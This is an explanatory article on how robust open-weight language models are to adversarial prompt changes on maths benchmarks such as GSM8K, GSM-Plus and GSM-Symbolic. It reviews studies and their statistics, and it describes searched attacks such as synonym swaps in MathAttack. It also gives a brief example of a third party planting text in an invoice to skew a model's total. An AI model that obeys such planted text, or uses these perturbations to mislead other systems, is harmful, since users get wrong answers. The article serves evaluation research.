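# How robustness to adversarial prompts differs between open-weight language models on maths problems

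## The models, the maths problems and the ways of measuring a loss

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It is robust to adversarial prompts to the extent that its answers stay right when the prompt changes in a way that should not matter. Researchers measure this on maths problems by posing the same set twice, once as written and once altered, and comparing the two scores. Maths problems suit this test because the answer is usually a single number that a program can check, and because reaching it takes several steps, and a stray word may cause an error in any of them.

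Models differ in how much accuracy they lose. The size of the difference depends on which models, problems and alterations the experimenter picks, and on how the loss is calculated from the scores before and after the alteration.

### Kinds of model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its size is how many it has, so a 7B model has seven billion. The largest open models now have hundreds of billions. The Chinese developer Z.ai lists 753 billion for GLM-5.2 in the model card *GLM-5.2-FP8*. Robustness experiments tend to use smaller models. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a widely used robustness test, covered open models from 7B to 70B.

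A model family is a group of models from one developer with related designs and training, such as Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta), Gemma (Google) or Mistral (Mistral AI). Open weights let two laboratories test exactly the same model years apart, whereas a company that serves a closed model can change it at any time. They also let an attacker try out prompts on a private copy before an attack.

A model family often includes several versions of the same size. A base model has only been trained to continue text, so testers usually put a few solved problems before the new one to show it what to do. An instruction-tuned model (often with "Instruct" or "chat" in its name) has had further training on requests and good replies, and can answer a question without solved examples. This further training may affect robustness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *PromptRobust*, an early benchmark of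 altered prompts, that the chat versions of Llama 2 were generally more robust to them than the base versions.

A maths-tuned model has had extra training on maths questions with worked solutions, which can greatly raise its score. Li and colleagues report that Llama 2 7B solved 13.4% of a set of grade-school problems, even with eight solved examples in its prompt. MetaMath 7B, which is Llama 2 7B trained further on about 395,000 maths examples, solved 66.7% of the same set. A comparison between "a Llama" and "a Mistral" is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the versions.

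Reasoning models are the newest kind. Almost any language model does better at maths when it writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before the answer. For years testers got these steps by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, but a reasoning model writes them without being asked, often at great length. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) see no obvious structural difference between reasoning models and the chat models that developers build them from. Reasoning models differ in their training, which commonly rewards the model when a simple program confirms its final answer.

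A developer can also train a model on long solutions written by a stronger model. The result, called a distilled model, is harder to assign to a single family. When DeepSeek trains a Qwen model on solutions from its own R1, for example, the model starts from Qwen's weights but learns R1's style of reasoning. Reasoning can also depend on a model's settings as well as its weights. Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5* describes two levels of thinking effort and a switch that turns thinking off, so the same download can behave like three different models in a test.

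### The problems

Most of the experiments use maths word problems like this invented one. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She burns 8 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. She sells each bag for 3 dollars. How much money does she take in?

The solution has four steps:

1. 6 × 12 = 72 rolls on the trays.
2. 72 − 8 = 64 rolls left to pack.
3. 64 ÷ 4 = 16 bags.
4. 16 × 3 = 48 dollars.

A model that overlooks the burnt rolls gets 18 bags and 54 dollars. Its later arithmetic is faultless and its answer is wrong.

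The best-known collection of such problems is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. People wrote its roughly 8,500 problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Cobbe and colleagues judge that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The test portion, which is the part that matters for robustness experiments, has 1,319 problems.

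The team chose the format partly because a single error can ruin a solution with many steps. The models of 2021 had no way to correct their own errors, so a solution that went wrong seldom recovered. But the models needed the steps. When the team trained a 6B model to give only the final answer, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Reasoning models are somewhat better at recovering, since some developers train them on solutions that contain an error followed by backtracking and a second try. Whether backtracking also helps against altered prompts has to be tested.

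MultiArith is an older and easier set of short word problems that need only a few operations. MATH, at the hard end, has 12,500 competition-style problems. Most testers use a 500-problem sample of it called MATH-500 (also written MATH500). The sample covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) reports that it was drawn uniformly at random from MATH's test problems, so its mix of subjects and levels should resemble that of the full test set.

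AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is harder still. It has two papers of 15 problems each year, and *USA* (2026), like most tests of language models, pools them into a set of 30. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is almost never right. With 30 problems, each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, so a small gap between two models may be due to chance.

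Today's best models have little left to gain on any of these sets. Z.ai's model card lists scores on AIME 2026 of 99.2% for GLM-5.2 and 94.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The exam has only thirty problems, so the 99.2% must be an average over several runs. These are the developer's own figures, but independent testers also find little room for improvement. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) leaderboard was 98.13% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the exam on new models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the ETH Zurich group that maintains the testing platform MathArena, reports that the platform's original competition sets became saturated within a year.

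Models reached the ceiling earlier on the grade-school sets, where it lies below 100% because some of the problems are faulty. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a sample of 300 GSM8K problems and checked by hand those where at least one leading model disagreed with the official answer. They removed 26 as badly posed and corrected the answer to one more, a total of 9%, although their introduction puts the share of errors at 5%. On the remaining 274, the open-weight models of January 2025 made few mistakes: DeepSeek-R1 made one, Llama 3.1 405B two, Qwen 2.5 72B seven and Mistral Small nineteen. On 171 cleaned MultiArith problems, the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models made none.

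Some benchmark problems still have bad reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K problem whose official answer depends on the less natural reading of the wording. Of 134 models, 107 followed the more natural reading, including every leading reasoning model. A model that scores 95% on the uncleaned set may therefore be making almost no real errors.

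A high score on unmodified problems does not show that a model is robust. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded problems from MATH, a benchmark many regard as saturated, and the accuracy of the 34 models they tested fell, most of all for the small models.

### What changes in the prompt, and who changes it

A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to the prompt. The baker's problem can illustrate the main kinds.

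| Perturbation | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changed words | "rolls" becomes "buns" | 48 |
| Typing errors | "She brns 8 rolls adn packs the rest" | 48 |
| Changed numbers | 14 rolls on each tray in place of 12 | 57 |
| Added text | "Her sister owns 5 trays." | 48 |
| Scrambled text | The words or sentences come in a different order | 48, if a reader can still work it out |

Changing the numbers in a problem keeps the method of solution but changes the answer, so the tester has to work out a new one. The other kinds of change should leave the answer alone, but they don't always. A program that searches for related words might replace "burns" with "bakes", and then nobody can say for certain how many rolls go into the bags. A model that fails to answer 48 has then done nothing wrong. When Zhu and colleagues asked people to judge their altered prompts, at least 85% found them acceptable,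 so the meaning of a minority of prompts may have drifted.

It also matters which part of the prompt the experimenter changes. A prompt often combines a general instruction ("Solve the following problem and give a number") with the problem itself. Zhu and colleagues altered only the instruction. They introduced misspellings, swapped in synonyms, added irrelevant text such as "and true is true" repeated five times, and used stilted English produced by translating instructions from six other languages. On their maths set, the two methods that swapped words cut accuracy by an average of 49% and 42% of its starting value, while the two that introduced misspellings cut it by 18% and 14%. Only two of the models with maths scores had open weights (Flan-T5-large and UL2, both old now), so these figures are weak evidence about current Qwen or Llama models. They do show that a claim that a model is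 "robust to altered prompts" is too vague to assess unless it specifies the alteration.

People often mislead a model by accident. They mistype, phrase things oddly and paste in more than they need, and Zhu and colleagues present their attacks mainly as a way to imitate such slips. A user may also be hostile, for instance a customer who words a refund request so that an automated clerk calculates too large a sum. The misleading text may also come from a third party. If a program feeds invoices or web pages to a model, whoever wrote them has written part of the prompt. The writer of an invoice can add a sentence that makes the model get the total wrong, and the user may never see it.

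The result a developer should care about depends on the likely source of the changes to a prompt. Typing errors are random, so the relevant figure is the average loss over many random errors. That average understates the risk from an attacker, who will search for a change that makes the model fail.

The adversarial prompts discussed here are attacks on accuracy, intended to make a model answer an innocent question wrongly. The word "adversarial" also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out material the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction, discussing jailbreaks under safety and input noise that causes false answers under robustness.

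A model that resists jailbreaks well does not necessarily stay accurate on maths problems when the prompt is adversarial, and the reverse is also true. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks and to the hijacking of AI agents than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but this judgement does not cover accuracy on maths problems. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists jailbreak prompts. They normally have no reason to undermine its accuracy, because they want its answers to be right.

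### Searched attacks and fixed test sets

An experimenter can find perturbations in two ways, and the resulting numbers are not comparable.

In a searched attack, a program tries many changes on the model under test and keeps whichever does most damage. Zhu and colleagues write the task as an optimisation. Let *P* be the instruction, *x* a problem, *y* its right answer and *f* the model. The program looks for the change δ, within a set *C* of permitted changes, that makes the model's total error as large as possible:

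max over δ in *C* of Σ *L*( *f*(*P* + δ, *x*), *y* )

Here *L* measures how wrong an answer is, and the sum runs over all the problems in the dataset. An attack on a single problem drops the sum and alters *x* instead of *P*. The set *C* prevents the program from replacing the whole prompt with nonsense. In practice the program changes a word, runs the model, checks whether the answers got worse, and repeats. This takes a lot of computation. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of about 100 passes through a dataset for each altered prompt.

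With a fixed test set, nobody has to search for adversarial prompts for each model, because researchers alter the problems once and give every model the same ones. Li and colleagues made eight variations of each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, 10,552 in all, and anyone can test a new model by having it answer them.

Searching for altered prompts that make a particular model fail comes closer to measuring its worst case than using a fixed set does. But the result depends on how long the search ran, and each model is tested on different prompts. A fixed set gives every model the same test, but it can miss weaknesses that no one thought to test for. Once the set is public, its problems can also end up in the training data of later models.

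Comparing models attacked directly with models given prompts found on another model can lead to mistakes. Zhu and colleagues could not afford to search for adversarial prompts on GPT-4, so they gave it prompts found by attacking ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out as one of the most robust models in the study, but they warn that this may only mean that attacks on ChatGPT do not work well on other models.

### Four measures of the loss

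Which of two models is more robust can depend on how the loss is measured. Suppose an attack lowers model A's accuracy on a set of problems from 95% to 75%, and model B's from 40% to 25%. Model A loses more percentage points (20 against 15), but model B loses a larger share of its original accuracy (37.5% against about 21%).

The absolute drop is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, in percentage points. A loses 20 points and B loses 15, so B looks better. The relative drop divides that loss by clean accuracy:

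(A_clean − A_attack) / A_clean

As a share of its original score, A loses 20/95, or about 21%, and B loses 15/40, or 37.5%, so A now looks better. Only the measure has changed, and the same reversal occurs in published results.

Zhu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both report the relative drop, which they call the "performance drop rate". This measure allows for the fact that a weak model has few points to lose. A model that starts at 13% cannot drop by 20 points, however brittle it is. But the relative drop is unstable when accuracy is low. If a model solves 4 problems in 100 without the attack and 3 with it, a single problem produces a relative drop of 25%. The absolute drop is easier to interpret, because it is the number of extra wrong answers per hundred that the attack causes. For someone who only has to choose between A and B, the relevant figure is accuracy under attack, which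 is 75% for A and 25% for B.

Multiple-choice questions add a complication, because a model that understands nothing still scores something. The chance-corrected drop removes the part of the score that guessing would earn, which is *c*:

(A_clean − A_attack) / (A_clean − c)

When answers are free numerical ones, as in GSM8K or AIME, *c* is close to zero and the formula again gives the relative drop. On multiple-choice questions with four options, *c* is 25%. If A and B had got their scores on such questions, A would have lost 20/70, or 29%, of its score above guessing, and B would have lost 15/15, or 100%.

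Attack success rate is the share of the problems a model solved before the attack that it gets wrong afterwards. When the attack is run only on problems the model has already solved, this equals the relative drop in accuracy. On a fixed test set it can be much higher than the relative drop, because some answers change from wrong to right under attack, which makes the relative drop smaller.

A drop in overall accuracy can hide many failures on problems a model had originally solved. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B solved 13.4% of the original problems and 8.1% of the variations, a relative drop of 39%, but it solved both members of a pair only 4.0% of the time. It therefore failed the variation in about 70% of the cases where it had solved the original, and roughly half of its successes on the variations came on problems whose originals it had failed. At such low accuracy, a fair share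 of the right answers to either version may be luck.

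## Rewritten problems and changed numbers: GSM-Plus, GSM-Symbolic and later tests

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested 25 models on GSM-Plus and found that some of its eight kinds of variation lowered accuracy far more than others. Their results are dated, since the strongest general-purpose open-weight model they tested was Llama 2 70B. But other researchers still run GSM-Plus on newer models, so it helps to know what its average score includes.

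### What GSM-Plus changes

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, which earns her 18 dollars. The problem's variations look like this.

| Variation | What happens to the egg problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of the same length | 16 becomes 20, and the other numbers change too | 27 |
| Longer numbers | 16 becomes 1600 and four becomes 400 | 2394 |
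| Decimals and fractions | Some whole numbers change type, such as 2.5 dollars for 2 | A new number |
| Added operation | Janet also uses two eggs for a hair mask | 14 |
| Reversed question | The problem supplies the 18 dollars and asks for the price of an egg | 2 |
| New wording | The same facts in other words | 18 |
| Irrelevant text | Two eggs go to a parrot and a neighbour replaces them | 18 |
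| Missing fact | The number of eggs laid disappears | None, and the model should say so |

GPT-4 drafted the variations, and human annotators revised about 19% of them. The reversed questions were the hardest to write, and only 30% of GPT-4's drafts of them passed the check.

All 25 models lost accuracy. The relative drop was 8% for GPT-4 and between 28% and 41% for the open-weight models. Most of the loss came from a few kinds of variation. New wording and new numbers of the same length barely lowered accuracy, and Llama 2 13B did slightly better with the new numbers. Most models lost more than 40% of their accuracy when an operation was added. When a necessary fact was missing, the open-weight models lost nearly all their accuracy, because they invented the fact and calculated an answer.

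Some of this may not be a lack of robustness. An added operation makes the problem longer, so even a model that reads perfectly can be expected to lose some accuracy. Li and colleagues reply that the variations are no harder for people, since their human solvers got 97% of a sample of originals right and 99% of the variations. The missing-fact problems instead measure whether a model will refuse to answer. A model that never refuses but is otherwise unaffected by the rewriting still has a relative drop of 12.5%, because one variation in eight has no answer. Without these problems, the relative drop of Llama 2 70B shrinks from 29% to 19%.

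The three sizes of Llama 2 show how much the measure matters.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on GSM-Plus | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.4% | 8.1% | 5.3 points | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 25.4% | 16.6% | 8.8 points | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 16.7 points | 29% |

The largest model loses the most points but the smallest share of its score. Testing whether size helps requires comparing models of different sizes that start from the same accuracy, and the results contain one exact match. MetaMath 7B and Abel 13B, both maths-tuned versions of Llama 2, each solved 66.7% of the original problems. Abel has nearly twice as many parameters but scored only one point higher on the variations, at 45.4% compared with 44.4%.

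In a less closely matched pair, the larger model held up better. Llama 2 70B, without extra maths training, fell 16.7 points from 56.7%, whereas Abel 7B fell 22.4 points from 59.5%. But the two also differ in training, and a model trained on thousands of GSM8K-style questions may have learned habits that only work on the original questions.

The best comparison between model families is between two 7B models with the same extra maths training, MetaMath on Llama 2 and MetaMath on Mistral. Their absolute drops in accuracy were similar, at 22.4 points for the Llama 2 version and 21.5 for the Mistral version. Their relative drops differed more, at 34% and 28%, mostly because the Mistral version had higher clean accuracy (78% against 67%).

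### GSM-Plus on newer, smaller models

Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, ran GSM-Plus on several Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They conclude that larger models are inherently more robust. These are the instruction-tuned models in their original precision:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on GSM-Plus | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
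| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 68.3% | 16.4 points | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 67.1% | 16.4 points | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95.4% | 82.7% | 12.7 points | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.1% | 83.7% | 11.5 points | 12% |

The two large models lost less by either measure, but size does not predict the losses very well. Llama-3.1-8B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5-3B and lost the same number of points. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many as Qwen2.5-32B and lost only 1.2 points fewer. Clean accuracy is almost equal within each of these pairs, so it fits the four results at least as well as size does. These results cannot show that clean accuracy is the cause, because the two models with high clean accuracy are also the two large ones, and four models are too few to separate the explanations. Model family seems to matter little here when clean accuracy is the same.

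The missing-fact problems may account for much of the loss. If these newer models failed all of them, as the open-weight models of 2024 nearly did, their scores on the other seven kinds of problem would be 8/7 of the totals in the table. Qwen2.5-32B would then score about 94.5% and Llama-3.1-70B about 95.6%, practically the same as on the original problems. The two small models would score about 78% and 77%, some 7 points below their accuracy on the originals, so the rewriting itself would have noticeably hurt only them. If the large models did notice that facts were missing from some problems, they must have lost more on the other kinds.

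Developers who download a model often compress it. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, hardly affected the drop in accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 points in an 8-bit version and 12.7 without compression. Pruning, which removes weights, did much more damage to overall accuracy. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B started at 51.9% and lost 16.7 points, about as many as the full model, but this was 32% of the pruned model's starting score.

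The smallest absolute drop that Srivastava and colleagues list is just under 5 points, for a pruned Mistral 7B that solved 30% of the original problems and 25% of the variations. Its relative drop of 16% is also smaller than that of Qwen2.5-3B, although Qwen2.5-3B solved far more of the variations (68%).

### GSM-Symbolic and the claim about reasoning

GSM-Plus has only one variation of each kind for each problem, so an unlucky choice of new numbers can make a model seem more sensitive to changes in that problem than it is. For GSM-Symbolic, released in 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, then filled each template in 50 ways to make a main set of 5,000 problems. The baker's problem would become "A baker fills *x* trays with *y* rolls each", with rules to keep the result sensible, such as that the number of burnt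 rolls can't exceed the total.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that accuracy was consistently lower on the new versions than on the 100 originals. They took this as a sign that the models' logical reasoning is limited. A model that can solve the baker's problem with 6 trays but not with 7 may be copying a pattern it learned from the original. They also tried harder versions and added irrelevant clauses.

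Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open-weight models, which come from the Gemma, Phi, Mistral and Llama 3 families and have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They used the original prompt, with eight solved examples, and found that 19 of the 20 models were less accurate on the new versions. The average drop was about 5 points. They disagree with Mirzadeh and colleagues about how many of these drops are larger than chance would produce.

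The two studies disagree widely about some models. For Gemma 7B, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 50.0% on the originals and 25.6% on the variants, a loss of 24 points, while Długosz and colleagues measured 48.0% and 47.7%. Długosz and colleagues suspect changes to the downloadable models or small differences in the prompt. A simpler explanation may be what looks like a copying error. In their comparison, the original study's results on the variants have the same score and spread for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, and several other pairs of base and tuned models also share a score, so the 24-point loss is best ignored.

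### Why fifty versions are not fifty tests

A model that tends to overlook the burnt rolls in the baker's problem will probably do so in most of the 50 versions, whatever the numbers are. Its wrong answers then reveal only one weakness, so the 50 versions provide less information about the model than 50 unrelated problems would.

This clustering appears in the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B, which got all 51 versions (the original and 50 variants) right or all 51 wrong for 56 of the 100 templates. For those templates, the variants add almost no information beyond the original.

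Ignoring the clustering makes a result look far more certain than it is. If a model is right about half the time, 5,000 independent questions would give its accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and 100 would give 5 points. The standard error for the variants lies somewhere between the two, depending on how alike the 50 versions of each problem are. More variants cannot make the baseline more precise, because it comes from only 100 answers to the original problems.

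Długosz and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects logistic model, a standard way of analysing answers that come in groups. For each language model it has the form

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *a* + *b* · *V* + *u*

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. *V* is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant. The term *u* is a random intercept, a separate adjustment for each template that allows some templates to be easier than others. The quantity of interest is *b*, the shift associated with being a variant after allowing for the template's difficulty. If *b* is zero, new names and numbers make no difference to the odds. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a right answer on a variant are half those on the original.

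The team used bootstrapping to estimate how much *b* could vary by chance. They drew 100 templates at random from the 100 available, with repeats allowed, and refitted the equation, keeping each template's original and variants together. They did this 2,000 times. Drawing templates rather than single answers matters because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems happened to be in the set. A drop counts as statistically significant at the 5% level if the 2,000 estimates of *b* fall almost entirely on one side of zero.

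Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change: Phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned), Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, Mathstral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Every family in the experiment had some models with a significant change and some without. The table gives some of the results. A *p*-value (*p*) below 0.05 is significant.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Change in points | *p*-value |
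|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | below 0.001 |
| Gemma 7B | 48.0% | 47.7% | −0.3 | 0.954 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 31.0% | 22.8% | −8.2 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | −7.6 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 77.0% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 90.0% | 87.6% | −2.4 | 0.378 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | +2.5 | 0.511 |

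Even eight significant results may be too many, because twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false positive on average when nothing has changed. After a standard correction for this, only Phi-2's result remains significant. The count also depends on the method, since a simpler calculation that the team tried first gave significant results for two more models.

The other 12 models are not necessarily robust. A non-significant result means that the data cannot rule out zero change, but often they cannot rule out a large change either. For Gemma 2 27B, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which includes both a severe loss and a considerable gain. Significance is also a poor basis for comparing models. The two versions of Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 and 7.1 points, and only the first loss is significant, but losses this similar do not show that instruction tuning made Llama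 3 robust.

Of the 20 changes, 19 are in the same direction, whereas chance alone would produce about ten. The models' results are not independent, because they all answered the same 100 originals and the same 5,000 variants, so anything that makes the variants a little harder lowers all the scores together. Even so, the pattern suggests a real effect of the variants or of the models' familiarity with the originals. The re-evaluation weakens the claim that each of these models fails to reason, but it does not show that changing the names and numbers does not lower scores.

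### Larger numbers

The variants are harder partly because of their numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets and found that those in the variants tend to be larger, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers had not grown significantly. For some cut-off value, the share of numbers below it differs by 12 percentage points between the sets, far more than chance would explain.

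To measure the effect, the team scored how large each problem's numbers are by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The baker's problem, with the numbers 6, 12, 8, 4 and 3, has a score of about 3.8. Changing the 12 to 120 would raise the score by 1. The team then added this score to the equation so that it could account for part of the drop.

With the original prompt, accuracy tended to be lower on problems with larger numbers for four of the eight models, including Phi-2. Once the equation accounted for number size, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four models: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. It remained significant for Phi-2, Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B.

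Here too, much of the estimated effect remains even though it is no longer statistically significant. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the effect is still there. For Phi-3.5-mini, it moved from 0.33 to 0.59, and the larger numbers in the problems seem to explain about half of the effect.

Długosz and colleagues argue that an arithmetic slip with a large number should not count as a failure of reasoning. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model understands a problem. But a shopkeeper who asks a model for a total is harmed by a wrong answer, whatever caused it.

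### The same problems in other prompt formats

The team then retested the eight models that had significant drops, using four new formats for the eight solved examples in the prompt. One format reworded the solutions in plain sentences, and another divided them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two had the model write a short Python function, with or without the same three-part layout, and a computer ran the function to get the answer.

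The drop was no longer significant in any of the four formats for five of the eight models: Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral, Llama 3 8B, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. If those models had been unable to handle new numbers, changing the layout of the examples should not have fixed the problem so easily.

However, the drop can disappear either because a model does better on the variants or because it does worse on the originals, so the raw scores are needed to interpret it. With the three headings, Gemma 2 9B rose from 61% to 71% on the variants and stayed near 70% on the originals, so the format helped. In the same format, Llama 3 8B fell from 55% to 16% on the originals and often returned an empty answer, so its small drop from originals to variants is not evidence of robustness.

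Phi-2's results gave the clearest clue to a cause. It solved 40% of the variants with the original prompt and 67% when it wrote a simple Python function, which closed the gap between variants and originals. Apparently it could set up the calculation but got the arithmetic wrong. When the computer did the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer affected its accuracy either. The drop for Gemma 2B persisted when the examples were only reworded but disappeared with the three headings. Długosz and colleagues suggest that listing the quantities first helps a small model keep track of which number belongs to which object, though they acknowledge that they studied only the model's answers and not its internal workings.

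The experiment covers older models of at most 27 billion parameters, none of which writes a long chain of thought by default. Its statistical lesson applies to any model, but its scores do not carry over to current models.

### New numbers for reasoning models

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) did find a sizeable loss on newer models when only the numbers change. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, they tested Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and a 70B model that they call DeepSeek-R1. The original R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the 70B version must be one of its distilled models. The "attack" in the title is a fixed test set, not a search for numbers that make a model fail.

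Changing the numbers in a problem automatically is difficult because the new answer must also be worked out. Mirzadeh and colleagues carefully wrote templates for 100 problems. Barker and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b do this work for each problem, and a program checked its output at every stage. Their example is a GSM8K problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72.

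1. The model writes the solution as a formula, April + April / divisor. The program puts in 48 and 2 and checks that the result is 72. If it is not, the problem is discarded.
2. The model notes which quantities may change and what limits apply. The number of friends, for instance, has to be a whole number.
3. It proposes new values, here 30 and 5, and the program calculates the new answer from the formula: 30 + 30/5 = 36.
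4. The model lists the exact phrases to replace. "Half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". The program makes the replacements and leaves the rest of the text alone.

A final check removes problems in which the text and the formula may no longer agree, usually because a number occurs twice. If a story says that each chair seats two people and repeats the "two" later, both have to change. Only 732 of 1,885 GSM8K problems passed every stage. Nearly all the problems in two sets of shorter ones did, with 1,597 of 1,700 from MAWPS, a collection of simple word problems, and 570 of 593 from MultiArith. The method avoids very large numbers, so they are a less plausible explanation here than they were for some of the GSM-Symbolic models.

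On altered GSM8K problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 80.6% and Gemma 4 scored 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12.2, 19.4 and 25.8 points. They report drops of 1.2 to 3.4 points on MAWPS and 0 to 1.8 points on MultiArith.

The reported drops on GSM8K are almost certainly too large because of how the problems were chosen. Barker and colleagues kept only problems whose originals gpt-oss-120b had solved, and measured every model's drop from 100%. That starting point is too high for Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 81.4% and 83.0% of the 2,000 originals. Many of the problems they failed must have been among those that gpt-oss-120b solved.

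The size of the error can be roughly estimated from the number of originals each model solved. gpt-oss-120b solved 1,885, and these were the problems that went into the procedure. Gemma 4 solved 1,627 originals in total, so it solved at most 86% of those 1,885. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure is at most 88%. If the 732 surviving problems were typical of the 1,885, the real drops would be at most about 12 points for Gemma 4 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1. But the surviving problems may be easier than average, because simply worded problems are easier to rewrite and probably easier to solve. In that case, the models started higher and lost more than this. Scoring each model on the originals of the same 732 problems would settle the question.

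For gpt-oss-120b, 100% is the correct score on the originals, but luck may have contributed to it. If a model's answers vary from run to run, it would fail some of the problems on a second run that it solved on the first, even with the text unchanged. Its clean accuracy of 94.3% limits this effect. In the worst case, where every problem had the same 94.3% chance of success, a second run on the unchanged problems would lose about 6 points. So ordinary variation could explain around half of the 12-point drop, and the other half would remain, again if the surviving problems are typical.

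A cruder comparison sets each model's score on the altered problems beside its clean accuracy on all the originals:

| Model | All GSM8K originals | Altered problems | Difference | Drop as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.3% | 87.8% | 6.4 points | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 2.4 points | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 7.2 points | 25.8 points |

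These two sets of problems are not the same, so the differences are rough. Even so, they show that the ranking of the models is uncertain, because gpt-oss-120b is the most robust of the three by the reported drops, while DeepSeek-R1 is the most robust by the differences.

The MAWPS results also show how the 100% baseline can mislead. DeepSeek-R1 solved 88.4% of all the original problems and 96.6% of the altered ones, but measured against that baseline, this rise of about 8 points appears as a drop of 3.4. The rise probably came from the selection, which removed problems that gpt-oss-120b failed or could not rewrite, rather than from the new numbers.

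Some of the wrong answers may also have little to do with arithmetic. Barker and colleagues mention that reasoning models sometimes produce output that is cut off or that the scoring program cannot read, and scores of 81% to 83% on the unaltered grade-school problems are suspiciously low for models of this generation. Some rewritten problems may also be faulty, since the checks were automatic and nobody went through all 732 problems by hand. This risk is greater on GSM8K, whose problems are longer, than on MultiArith, where gpt-oss-120b solved every altered problem.

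The difference between the datasets is still the most reliable part of the result. All three models scored lower on the altered GSM8K problems than on the full set of originals, but none did on MAWPS or MultiArith, even though the same procedure produced all the altered problems. Current open-weight models can evidently handle new numbers in short problems, but they appear to lose some accuracy on longer ones, probably well under the reported 12 to 26 points.

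## One changed word, searched for separately on each model

GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic are fixed test sets, whereas a searched attack is tailored to each model by searching for changes that make it fail. A single changed word may be enough. Two such attacks, from 2023 and 2025, alter the maths problem, not the general instruction.

### Synonyms that leave the sums alone

Swapping words in a maths problem is risky, because many of them affect the answer. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MathAttack*, dealt with this by protecting the words most likely to matter. A program marks every person, number, time and place in the problem, and the attack may not touch them. The search then has three steps:

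1. It hides each remaining word in turn and measures how much this lowers the probability of the right answer. It starts with the word that lowers it most.
2. It replaces that word with synonyms, trying the most similar first.
3. If the model's answer becomes wrong, the search ends. If the answer is still right but has become less probable, the synonym stays and the search continues, so an altered problem may contain several new words.

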